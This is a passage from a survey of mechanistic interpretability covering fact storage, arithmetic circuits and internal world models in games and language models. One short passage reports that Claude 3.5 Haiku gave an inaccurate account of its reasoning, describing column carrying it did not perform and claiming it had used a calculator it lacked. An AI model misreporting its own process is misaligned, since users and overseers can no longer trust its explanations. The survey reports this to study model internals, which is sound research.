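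*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) provides more recent evidence from much larger models. It tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size. In mixture-of-experts models, accuracy followed the total number of parameters more closely than the number used for each token, as one would expect if most of the experts' weights store knowledge.

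Li also compared older models with newer ones. On ordinary benchmarks, the model size needed to reach a given score has halved about every three and a half months. If accuracy on rare facts had followed this trend, it would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month at a fixed model size. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This supports the distinction between a program that developers can shrink and a table that they can't. One of Li's filters exaggerates the link with size, because it removed questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. But that filter doesn't obviously explain the lack of improvement over time. The test also doesn't show whether facts and skills occupy different weights.

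### Removing memory from a trained model

If facts and skills occupy different weights, it should be possible to remove one and keep the other. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). They used curvature, which measures how sharply prediction error rises when the weights change in a particular direction. A memorised passage may depend heavily on one direction, but different passages depend on different ones, so each of these directions has little curvature when averaged over many texts, compared with a direction that many texts use.

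They wrote each MLP weight matrix as

$$W=\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top},$$

where the $v_j$ are directions in the layer's input and the $u_i$ are directions in its output. They estimated the curvature of each piece as $\lambda_i\mu_j$. Here $\mu_j$ is the average squared activation along $v_j$, and $\lambda_i$ is the average squared gradient along $u_i$, which reflects how much the error depends on that output. They kept the pieces with the most curvature until these accounted for 60% of the total, and deleted the rest.

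The researchers did this in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training data are public. The edited model kept these shares of its original performance:

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edit weakened different kinds of recall to different degrees. It removed most verbatim recitation but preserved most of the performance on questions answered from memory. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8. Accuracy fell less on common facts than on rare ones. It hardly changed for the largest city in a country but fell by 78% for companies' chief executives.

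The method may therefore separate weights by how often the model uses them, and only indirectly by whether they store facts. A constantly used fact would have high average curvature, while a rarely used general procedure would have low curvature. This would explain why arithmetic suffered along with rare facts. The experiment is good evidence that some reasoning can survive the loss of many memorised details, but the deleted weights are not simply the model's stored facts.

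### Models with a built-in table

Some designers now give the model an explicit table from the start. In January 2026, researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University introduced Engram, a lookup memory for mixture-of-experts models. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe how it works. At each position, a fixed formula converts the last two or three tokens into row numbers in a large table. The model retrieves those rows and computes a key $k$ and a value $v$ from them. It then adds $\alpha v$ to its activations $h$, followed by a small adjustment, where

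$$\alpha=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar h\cdot\bar k}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

The bars mean that the model first rescales the two vectors, $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1 that acts as a gate. The gate is near 0 when the retrieved rows don't fit the context, and it tends to be high at the end of fixed phrases such as "Alexander the Great".

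An ordinary model builds up its representation of such phrases over several layers. In one example, a model's activations at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" first represented a country, then a royal title, and finally, by the sixth layer, the person. A table can supply the whole phrase in one step. Activations in Engram's fifth layer were most similar to those around the twelfth layer of an ordinary model of the same size.

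The main test model has 26.7 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them in the table. When Cheng and colleagues switched the table off, the model kept 29–44% of its performance on factual tests and 81–93% on reading comprehension. This is the clearest division between stored knowledge and other abilities in any of these experiments, but it may be overstated because the other layers were never trained to work without the table.

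An ordinary model of the same size scored 48.8 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and Engram scored 50.7. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, the scores were 50.9 and 55.9. The ordinary model had therefore stored nearly as many facts without a special table. The table helped more with reasoning, perhaps because it left more layers free for that work. Nobody can read facts directly from the table, because its rows are lists of numbers that several phrases can share. The rest of the model, the "program", still has 21 billion parameters.

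Models don't always use such a table. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on Metis-1.6, describes two models in which training closed the gates, so that removing the table had almost no effect. The report suggests this happened because earlier layers already combined neighbouring tokens and because too many phrases shared the same rows. The second explanation is uncertain because, according to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), another team gave the most common phrases their own rows and saw no improvement at the same total size.

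A built-in table makes new facts easier to locate. *EngramEdit* (2026) reports 2,000 successive edits that changed 9,253 rows, or between four and five per fact. Disabling the changes for a given fact stopped the model from recalling the new version. But the original rows remained active throughout, so this shows where the edits are stored, not where training had stored the old facts.

Retrieval can also be difficult when storage is not. The system in *Engram Injection* (2026) stores dated facts in learned parameters and receives the current time separately. It had to choose between the versions of a fact that were valid before and after a change. Both variants of the method scored zero on 62 pairs of such questions, which used a time gap not seen in training. Searching a text store and giving the model the result succeeded on all 62 pairs. A retrieval program has to include rules for when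 a fact applies, and these may take up more of the description than the three-step account suggests.

### Facts that follow rules

Many facts are partly predictable, so they belong partly in a table and partly in a program. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, each person works in the city where their employer has its headquarters. The working cities of a million people could therefore be stored as a rule and 263 entries, one for each employer, instead of a million entries.

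Other rules have exceptions. Most English nouns form their plural with "s", but a model has to memorise "children". Google DeepMind calls this "memorisation with rules of thumb", and expects researchers to find meaningful intermediate steps for the rule but not for the exceptions. If 200 of 10,000 nouns were irregular, specifying which ones would take about 1,400 bits, plus the bits needed to spell their plurals. The description would need both a rule and a table of exceptions, but it would still be much shorter than a list of 10,000 plurals.

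Training can also replace a lookup table with a short procedure that gives the same answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses networks that first memorise their training examples and much later begin to solve new ones. In some of these networks, a measure of complexity based on description length rises during memorisation and falls as the network starts to generalise.

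Arithmetic is the hardest case to classify. One problem in Merullo's tests asked for the total number of sheep in three cities. The edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original and correctly found 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many sums as facts, or that it may calculate them with precise directions that few other inputs need. Deleting the low-curvature pieces would cause the same mistake in either case.

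## Single procedures or many heuristics: the case of arithmetic

Researchers can trace how a model adds numbers to find out whether it memorises sums or calculates them. The answer affects how long a description of the model has to be. A table of sums gets about four times as long when the range of numbers doubles, while the rules for column addition stay the same length. Arithmetic is also a good test because researchers already know what an exact method looks like.

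### Adding angles

The clearest case of a single procedure is a small transformer that learned modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113. It has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, which it memorised first. It got the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

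For a few whole numbers $k$, the network turns each number $a$ into an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and stores the angle's sine and cosine. It then combines the two angles, $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, using

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

and the matching identity for the sine. This gives it the scores described earlier, in which each term $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ equals 1 when the candidate answer $c$ is right.

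For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which wraps around to 17. One of the network's values of $k$ is 14, which makes each unit 14/113 of a turn, or about 44.6 degrees. The number 50 lands at 70.1 degrees and 80 at 328.1 degrees. The identity gives $0.341\times0.849-0.940\times(-0.528)\approx0.79$, which is the cosine of 38.2 degrees, the angle where 17 lands.

But 25 lands only 3.2 degrees away from 17, so its score for $k=14$ is 0.998, almost as high as 17's. The network separates the two by using five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 17 scores 5 in total and 25 scores about 1.4.

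A weighted sum of these five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda's team replaced the real scores with that sum, the already tiny prediction error fell by about 80%. Removing the five frequencies left the network no better than guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its predictions. Besides the formula, it takes 22 bits to specify which five of the 56 distinct frequencies the network uses, compared with about 87,000 bits for a table of all the answers.

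Other networks may need a different formula. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), models trained on this task can learn an alternative called the "pizza" algorithm, and one network can contain several algorithms in parallel.

### A bag of heuristics

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. To see what they learn, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) ran prompts such as "226 − 68 =" through four models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with its output on an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". They counted a component as important if the replacement made the original answer, 158, less likely or the unrelated prompt's answer, 38, more likely.

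In Llama3-8B, three attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, and MLP layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer. This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four operations. Keeping faithfulness high required only about 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers, or about 3,200 per operation.

Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns. Some are active when one of the numbers or the result falls in a certain range, others when it leaves a certain remainder after division, and others when its digits fit a pattern, such as a 6 in the tens place. A few respond when the two numbers are equal. A program that compared each neuron with a list of such heuristics found a match for 91% of the neurons.

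For 226 − 68, one neuron in layer 24 is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Another is active because the result ends in 8. Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers being subtracted. One of these is active when the second number is 5 to 25 more than a multiple of 50, as 68 is, and seems to prepare information for later layers.

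To see how such neurons can pick out an answer, suppose that each one adds 1 to the score of every number that fits its pattern, and that another, hypothetical neuron covers the range from 130 to 160. Then 158 scores 3, while 138, 155 and 168 score 2 each. No single neuron determines the answer, and the contributions can be added in any order.

Nikankin's team tested this by removing all the neurons that matched one heuristic. For addition, average accuracy fell to 56% on sums that fit the heuristic and to 86% on sums that didn't. For multiplication, the figures were 80% and 89%, a much smaller gap. The losses weren't larger partly because several heuristics support each answer.

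The intact models varied a great deal in how often they were right:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The division problems ignore remainders, so the answer to half of them is 0, which makes division look easier for the weaker models. The problems Llama3-8B got wrong had slightly more neurons with matching heuristics than the problems it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a lack of heuristics. But those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the right answer.

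Nikankin and colleagues place this mechanism between memorisation and an algorithm, and a rough count of bits is consistent with that. A table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 300 takes about 840,000 bits. The tests for addition covered nearly 60 heuristics, so giving each of the 3,200 neurons one heuristic and an 8-bit strength takes about 45,000 bits, far fewer than the table but far more than the rules for column addition. The description would also be imperfect, since a neuron counts as a match if it fits the heuristic on 60% of the relevant problems.

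The model doesn't need a separate set of heuristics for each way of asking. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared arithmetic problems written in symbols, as word problems and as Python code in three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The most important neurons overlapped across the three formats, while less important ones were more specific to one format. When a model failed in one format, copying the shared neurons' activations from a format in which it had succeeded corrected over 97% of additions and subtractions. But these neurons are in the layers that produce the answer, so the copied activations may simply have contained the answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the formats share their final steps than that they share the whole calculation.

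### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B and reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. They found that the models' activations for a number $a$ roughly follow

$$h_a \approx C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big]_{T=2,5,10,100},$$

where $C$ is a fitted matrix. The first term is a straight line and the others are four circles, so the shape is a kind of helix. The circle with period 10 represents the last digit, and the one with period 2 represents whether the number is odd or even.

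To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number and then replaced the activations for that number. Substituting the real activations for the right number raised the right answer's score by 8.34 logits. Substituting activations computed from the nine-term formula alone raised it by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a formula made of powers of $a$.

In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers to the final position. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after the method in the modular addition network. They approximated the inputs of the most important neurons with sums of waves, which preserved about 75% of the performance that the real inputs gave.

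However, they couldn't find the step that turns the helices for 36 and 59 into the helix for 95, though they suspect that it uses trigonometric identities. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

### A rough size and a last digit

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the size of the answer, with latents for "near 36" and "near 60" leading to one for a sum near 92. A parallel pathway works out the last digit, using a latent that responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. This latent promotes answers ending in 5, like an entry in a memorised addition table. The two results together give 95.

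Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is wrong by less than 5 is enough to choose between them. Haiku therefore doesn't have to carry a 1 from one column to the next. But when asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

Haiku reuses some latents, including the one for "6 plus 9", in texts without a written sum. For example, the "6 plus 9" latent is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. Volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the first volume. When Anthropic's researchers replaced this latent with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The researchers don't know how the model recognises that a text calls for addition.

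### One process at two levels

For addition, the three accounts are mostly compatible. A neuron that takes input from the circle with period 10 is active for sums with a certain last digit, so it is a remainder heuristic in Nikankin's terms and could also be part of Haiku's pathway for the last digit. A neuron that takes input from a circle with a longer period is active over a broad interval of sums, much like a range heuristic.

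*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence for this. It examines 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. Removing them reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing the layer's other MLP neurons instead reduced it only to 86%. Each of the 28 neurons has an activation that rises and falls with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 as the sum increases, and each writes to a circular representation with the same period. Removing the two neurons with period 2 caused the model's predictions to spread to neighbouring numbers, so that an even sum might get an odd answer.

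The model also uses the same neurons to answer calendar questions. Feucht and colleagues found that when it adds six months to August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. The activations for months lie around a circle, so the model could instead have moved halfway around it. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from the August question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Even when the model named the wrong month, it had often calculated the right sum.

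These 28 neurons are much easier to describe as six groups with different periods than as 28 separate rules. But they belong to one layer, and the experiments left the other layers in place, so they can't replace the 3,200 neurons in Nikankin's circuit. They also don't fully explain the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find. On calendar questions, about 17 of the neurons multiply a signal from one input by a signal from the other, the kind of product the trigonometric identities require. On ordinary sums, none of them separates the inputs so clearly.

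The accounts are less compatible for other operations. When GPT-J multiplied by 1.5, the helix preserved less of the useful information than a general-purpose summary of the same size. Nikankin's team found a multiplication neuron in Llama3-8B that responds to multiples of 13, and none of the helix's circles has that period. Addition could therefore have a fairly short description, while multiplication and division could need a longer list of special rules.

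Another shortcut appears when models add longer numbers. A model that writes the hundreds digit of 147 + 255 first has to predict whether the tens will carry. The tens digits add up to 9, so this depends on the units. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that the models it tested look only one digit ahead and fail in exactly these cases, where column addition would not. It finds the same limitation when the models add more than two numbers, regardless of model size or how the models split numbers into tokens.

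Finding heuristics in a model doesn't rule out that it also uses an exact method. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) makes this point about comparing measurements, where a model may use both. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that a unified account of arithmetic is still missing.

### The heuristics hypothesis

A 2024 forum post proposed that neural networks work entirely through heuristics, which it defined as simple, local, understandable functions learned from training data, such as lookups or logical tests. On this view, each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. Researchers would partly succeed if they could explain each run of the model in terms of heuristics, and would fully succeed if they knew every heuristic and how they combine.

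The obvious objection is that the hypothesis predicts nothing, because any computation breaks down into simple functions if the number of functions is unlimited. Even column addition would then count as a bag of heuristics. The post's author accepted that some versions of the hypothesis are unfalsifiable, but thought it was easier to test the claim that people could understand the resulting pieces.

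A commenter replied that a system can be hard to understand even when each of its parts is easy to understand. Anyone can learn what a logic gate does, but a computer is still incomprehensible when described gate by gate. The circuit that always outputs TRUE has the same problem with only 15 gates, because its behaviour depends on how the gates are arranged. The author answered that people would rarely need to understand so many heuristics at once, and could use automated tools to help. That is plausible for a single sum, but it doesn't describe the whole model.

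The same commenter suggested ways to make the hypothesis testable, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five earlier ones and influence fewer than five later ones. The author preferred to wait for more experiments before adding such limits. Addition would probably fail this test, because many neurons across many layers contribute to each answer. A better test, based on the helix, is whether a few shared variables can explain a large group of heuristics. When they can, as is at least partly true for addition, the description is shorter than the list of neurons.

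### Written steps and calculators

All these experiments concern models that answer immediately. A model that writes out its working can do column subtraction one step at a time. For 226 − 68, it can borrow to get 16 − 8 = 8, borrow again to get 11 − 6 = 5, and then write down the remaining 1. Each step needs only a small table of one-digit facts. For addition, 200 entries cover every pair of digits with and without a carry.

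The same table then works for numbers of any length, as long as the model keeps track of its place and makes no mistakes. If each step were right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, a sum with 100 steps would be right about 90% of the time. A description of the model would still have to explain how it chooses and follows the written procedure, but the table could stay small.

This makes it harder to infer anything about the mechanism from good performance. Another commenter on the forum post cited a theoretical result that even linear next-token predictors can, in principle, carry out any algorithm if they write down intermediate steps. The commenters also disagreed about an experiment in which GPT-4 decoded messages whose letters had been shifted along the alphabet. It did unusually well with a shift of 13, which suggests memorisation because that shift is common online. It also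 did better with small shifts than with large ones, as it would if it moved one letter at a time and sometimes made a mistake. The post's author replied that a heuristic for moving one letter, applied repeatedly, would give the same result. The two sides therefore seem to disagree mainly about what counts as an algorithm.

The written working also doesn't always show how the model reached its answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers could see it working out the square root of 64 internally, as it had written. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and it seems to have guessed.

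Researchers have not yet tested whether the largest models add in the same way. The 2026 studies of heuristic neurons and calendar sums used models with at most 8 billion parameters. In Nikankin's experiments, Llama3-70B closely resembled Llama3-8B, which is some evidence that the mechanism persists in larger models. But Llama3-70B is an older model, and the experiments did not let it write out its working.

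If a model can use a calculator, most of the arithmetic happens outside the network. The model still has to detect when a calculation is needed, enter the right numbers and use the result correctly, and those steps would need a mechanistic explanation. The calculator itself already has a short, exact explanation because people wrote its program.

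## Internal world models in games and language

Addition needs only two numbers, but many predictions depend on a long history. In a board game, every earlier move can affect which moves are legal next, but only through the position on the board. If players had eight legal moves at each turn, there would be $8^{30}\approx10^{27}$ possible sequences for the first 30 moves, too many for any network to store the legal next moves for each one separately. A network that tracked the board could use one short set of rules for every sequence.

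Researchers call such a representation of the situation behind the input an internal world model. It shortens the description of how the network chooses its output, because that description can refer to board positions instead of move histories. It doesn't shorten the record of the current game. A list of 30 moves with eight choices each takes 90 bits, while a board of 64 squares, each black, white or empty, takes up to $64\log_2 3\approx101$ bits.

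### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model, Othello-GPT, had one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, and it was not told that the squares formed a board. After training, it ranked an illegal move first only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorised games can't explain this, because a copy trained without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves was wrong only 0.02% of the time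 on games it had never seen.

To test whether the network represents the board, they trained probes, small classifiers that predict what is on each square from the network's activations. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on as few as 1.7% of squares. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20%, compared with about 27% when applied to an untrained network.

Li's team also edited this board to test whether the network uses it. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach.

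Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network stores the board more simply, with each disc represented as "mine" or "yours" from the viewpoint of the player about to move. Linear probes for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy, while linear probes for black and white reached at most 75%. Let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The colour of a disc is then the product $mt$, which is not a linear function of $m$ and $t$, so a network can store ownership linearly without storing colour linearly.

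This also made editing easier, because they could change a disc's owner just by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. These edits left an average of 0.10 errors. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned very similar board features.

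These results suggest a short description of Othello-GPT: it works out the board and then applies the rules. But Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it had the whole board right. They suspected that simpler circuits could find the legal moves once few squares were empty. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predicted moves in these positions, so it seemed to use the board as well.

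### Many rules for one board

A person would update the board after each move, which takes up to 60 steps in sequence. Othello-GPT has only eight layers. While it is working out the current board, it also can't look up the finished boards from earlier moves, because those exist only in later layers. It has to use intermediate results instead.

A team that analysed the network in 2024 concluded that it does this with many local rules, each usually right. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule carried out by one neuron in the second layer. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who just moved. A4 to D4 form a line running inwards from the edge. D4 is one of the four central squares, which are never empty, so the rule doesn't need to check whether it is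 occupied.

Suppose B4 and C4 hold white discs, D4 holds a black one, and Black plays A4. The move traps the two white discs and turns them black, so the rule correctly assigns all three squares to Black. But if all three squares held white discs and Black played A4 to trap other white discs along the edge, the three would stay white and the rule would be wrong about each of them. When the rule is wrong, the network takes more layers to reach the correct board, as other rules outweigh the error.

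The network also uses many parts to get from the board to the legal moves. A programmer could write one test for trapped discs and apply it in eight directions from any square. Writing the test out separately for each square gives 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal. The 2024 team found neurons in three of the later layers that matched about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly, with separate neurons for separate squares. These rules are much longer than the program, but they may not be wasteful, because the network has to check every square at once and would need many copies of a general test anyway. The team also couldn't rule out that the network contains a shorter algorithm alongside these rules.

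Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees fitted 913 of the 2,048 neurons well ($R^2$ above 0.7). There are 320 possible questions, so specifying one takes 8.3 bits. A full tree has 15 questions and 16 predicted values at 8 bits each, which comes to about 250 bits. The 512 input weights of one neuron take 8,192 bits at 16 bits each.

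When the researchers replaced the well-fitted neurons with their trees, the network stayed accurate, but removing those neurons badly damaged its performance. In another test, they removed only the neurons for a particular pattern. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the probability of the move to less than a tenth in 34% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 8% of positions where a different pattern did. The trees therefore identify real causes, but other parts of the network usually kept the move fairly likely. The trees also take the true board as given, so they explain little about how the network works out the state of the board.

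Another researcher tested that earlier step directly by writing rules for which discs a move flips, matching them to neurons, and removing every neuron except those whose rule applied to the current move. In most layers, the remaining neurons reproduced the network's flips no better than removing all the neurons did. The test covered only one family of rules, but it shows that a neuron can appear to follow a rule even when such rules are not enough to replace the layer.

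In the master's thesis *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) applied transcoders to a smaller, six-layer network that plays on a six-by-six board. Decision trees used about 700 hand-written properties of the game to predict when each latent was active. In layer 0, the predictions were almost perfect for 58.1% of latents, with F1 scores above 0.99 (a score of 1 means no missed or false activations). In layer 5, only 1.8% of latents scored above 0.99, although 70.8% scored above 0.90.

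The transcoders reproduced the network's play almost perfectly, so Zhang attributes the decline to more complex representations in later layers. But the layer 5 transcoder had an average of 228 latents active at a time, compared with 14 in layer 0, to describe activations with only 128 dimensions. Such a dense code gives little reason to expect readable latents, so some of the decline may come from the transcoder itself.

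### Whether the board carries over to new tasks

A network that organises games by their boards should also use the board when learning something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with a method they call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way when the data allow several.

They first give every board a random label of 0 or 1. They then train a copy of the network on 100 examples with these labels and record its predictions for other games. After repeating this with 100 sets of labels, they compare the predictions $\hat y$ for pairs of games:

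$$\text{R-IB}=P(\hat y_i=\hat y_j\mid\text{same board}),\qquad \text{D-IB}=P(\hat y_i\ne\hat y_j\mid\text{different boards}).$$

They rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that gave every game the same label would score perfectly on the first and badly on the second.

Their Othello transformer made legal moves 99.9% of the time, but scored only 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to play had not made the network more likely to generalise by board. It was more likely to treat two different boards alike if they had the same legal moves, as might be expected from training that rewarded only move prediction.

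However, Othello training helped with other tasks that depend on the board. The transformer was 96% accurate at judging which colour had more discs, compared with 75% without that training. Some information about the board therefore carries over to these tasks, even though the network doesn't sort games by their boards by default.

The researchers found similar weaknesses in a simple navigation task, tracking a position on a line of five places. The transformer always made legal moves but scored only 0.48 on treating different routes to the same place alike. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies walks on a grid and links the representations that emerge to predictive statistics.

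Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999). They then trained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, such as $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and none was close to Newton's. The same search recovered Newton's law from a simple predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities.

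The network evidently didn't rely on Newton's law, and the researchers conclude that it learned piecemeal heuristics. But it could have learned a different compact method. Kepler predicted orbits accurately using ellipses, without any law of force, and a network that did the same would also fail this test.

### Forcing illegal moves in chess

A chess model can make legal moves almost all the time and still have large gaps in its world model. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models with 86 million parameters each. The models with the most training data made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary games. They then wrote an opponent that always chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. This opponent forced an illegal move in at least 97% of games against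 every model trained on random games.

A model trained on 16 million human games did better, making an illegal move in about 39% of games. But when the games began with 60 random moves, the figure rose to 86%, which means much of its apparent reliability depended on familiar positions. Many models also abruptly began to fail after 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, which we would not expect if they relied only on the board.

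Linear probes could also decode the board from these models. Balogh and Jelasity tried to force errors by choosing moves that made the probe decode the wrong board. In the models with the most training data, only 2–19% of the resulting illegal moves would have been legal on the decoded board. Most of the illegal moves therefore had some other cause, and the researchers conclude that the probed board has no causal role in most of the models. That conclusion may be too strong, because they probed only the last layer, by which point a model would already have used its board. The models could also have made the mistake when going from board to move.

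### A definition that allows partial world models

These studies disagree partly because they mean different things by "world model". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition based on a network's activations, whatever its performance. Let $w$ be the state of the world, $\alpha(w)$ the data it produces, and $f_1$ the network up to some layer. The network contains a world model if

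$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big)=\varphi(w)$$

holds approximately for two simple functions. The function $\varphi$ reduces the world to a summary, such as a board, and $g$ reads that summary from the activations, as a linear probe does.

Further conditions rule out trivial cases. The world model is "learned" if no equally simple function can compute the summary from the raw input, and "emergent" if none can compute it from the output. It is "causal" if it determines some aspect of the output, and "complete" if it determines all of it. A "local" world model works only for some inputs.

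By this definition, Othello-GPT has a causal world model that is incomplete, because other heuristics also affect its moves. Poor transfer to new tasks isn't evidence against this, and an occasional illegal move shows only that the model is imperfect. Perfect play wouldn't establish a world model, since a lookup table could play tic-tac-toe perfectly.

### Language models

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that researchers will find at most local world models in general-purpose systems. In one example, researchers adapted a 2021 language model to a narrow domain and gave it English descriptions of a series of actions. The model's activations represented the resulting situation, but there is no evidence that this representation helped explain how the model handled other text.

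A model also doesn't have to use a single procedure to track a situation. Rai and colleagues found in 2026 that when Qwen2.5-7B tracks which box holds which object, its circuit for the first object works poorly for the eighth.

Evidence on space and time is easier to find but harder to interpret. Researchers reported in 2023 that language models represent geography and dates linearly, and *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar case for space. But counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough linear map of geography, so a probe may be finding structure that was in the data. The same problem applies to the circle of months, which appears even in simple word embeddings. Such maps can describe the activations compactly without showing that the model uses them to compute anything.

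A model can also fail to apply a law it has learned. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all advanced models in mid-2025, the path of a planet and the strength of the force on it at 10 of 450 moments, then asked them to estimate the remaining values. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. Newton's law of gravitation had presumably appeared many times in the training data of all three models, but most of their estimates were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have been released since.

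Othello-GPT is still the clearest case of a compact representation produced by a procedure that isn't compact. Its representation of the board takes about 100 bits, but the rules that produce and use it seem to number in the thousands. The represented board is usually enough to predict or change the next move, because it determines which moves are legal. But an account based only on the board never predicts an illegal move, so it can't explain the one move in 10,000 that Othello-GPT gets wrong. Explaining those errors, or giving a complete account of how the network works, requires describing the procedure. The board makes that description easier to write, because each rule can refer to squares instead of hundreds of activations.

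## Circuits that recur across inputs and models

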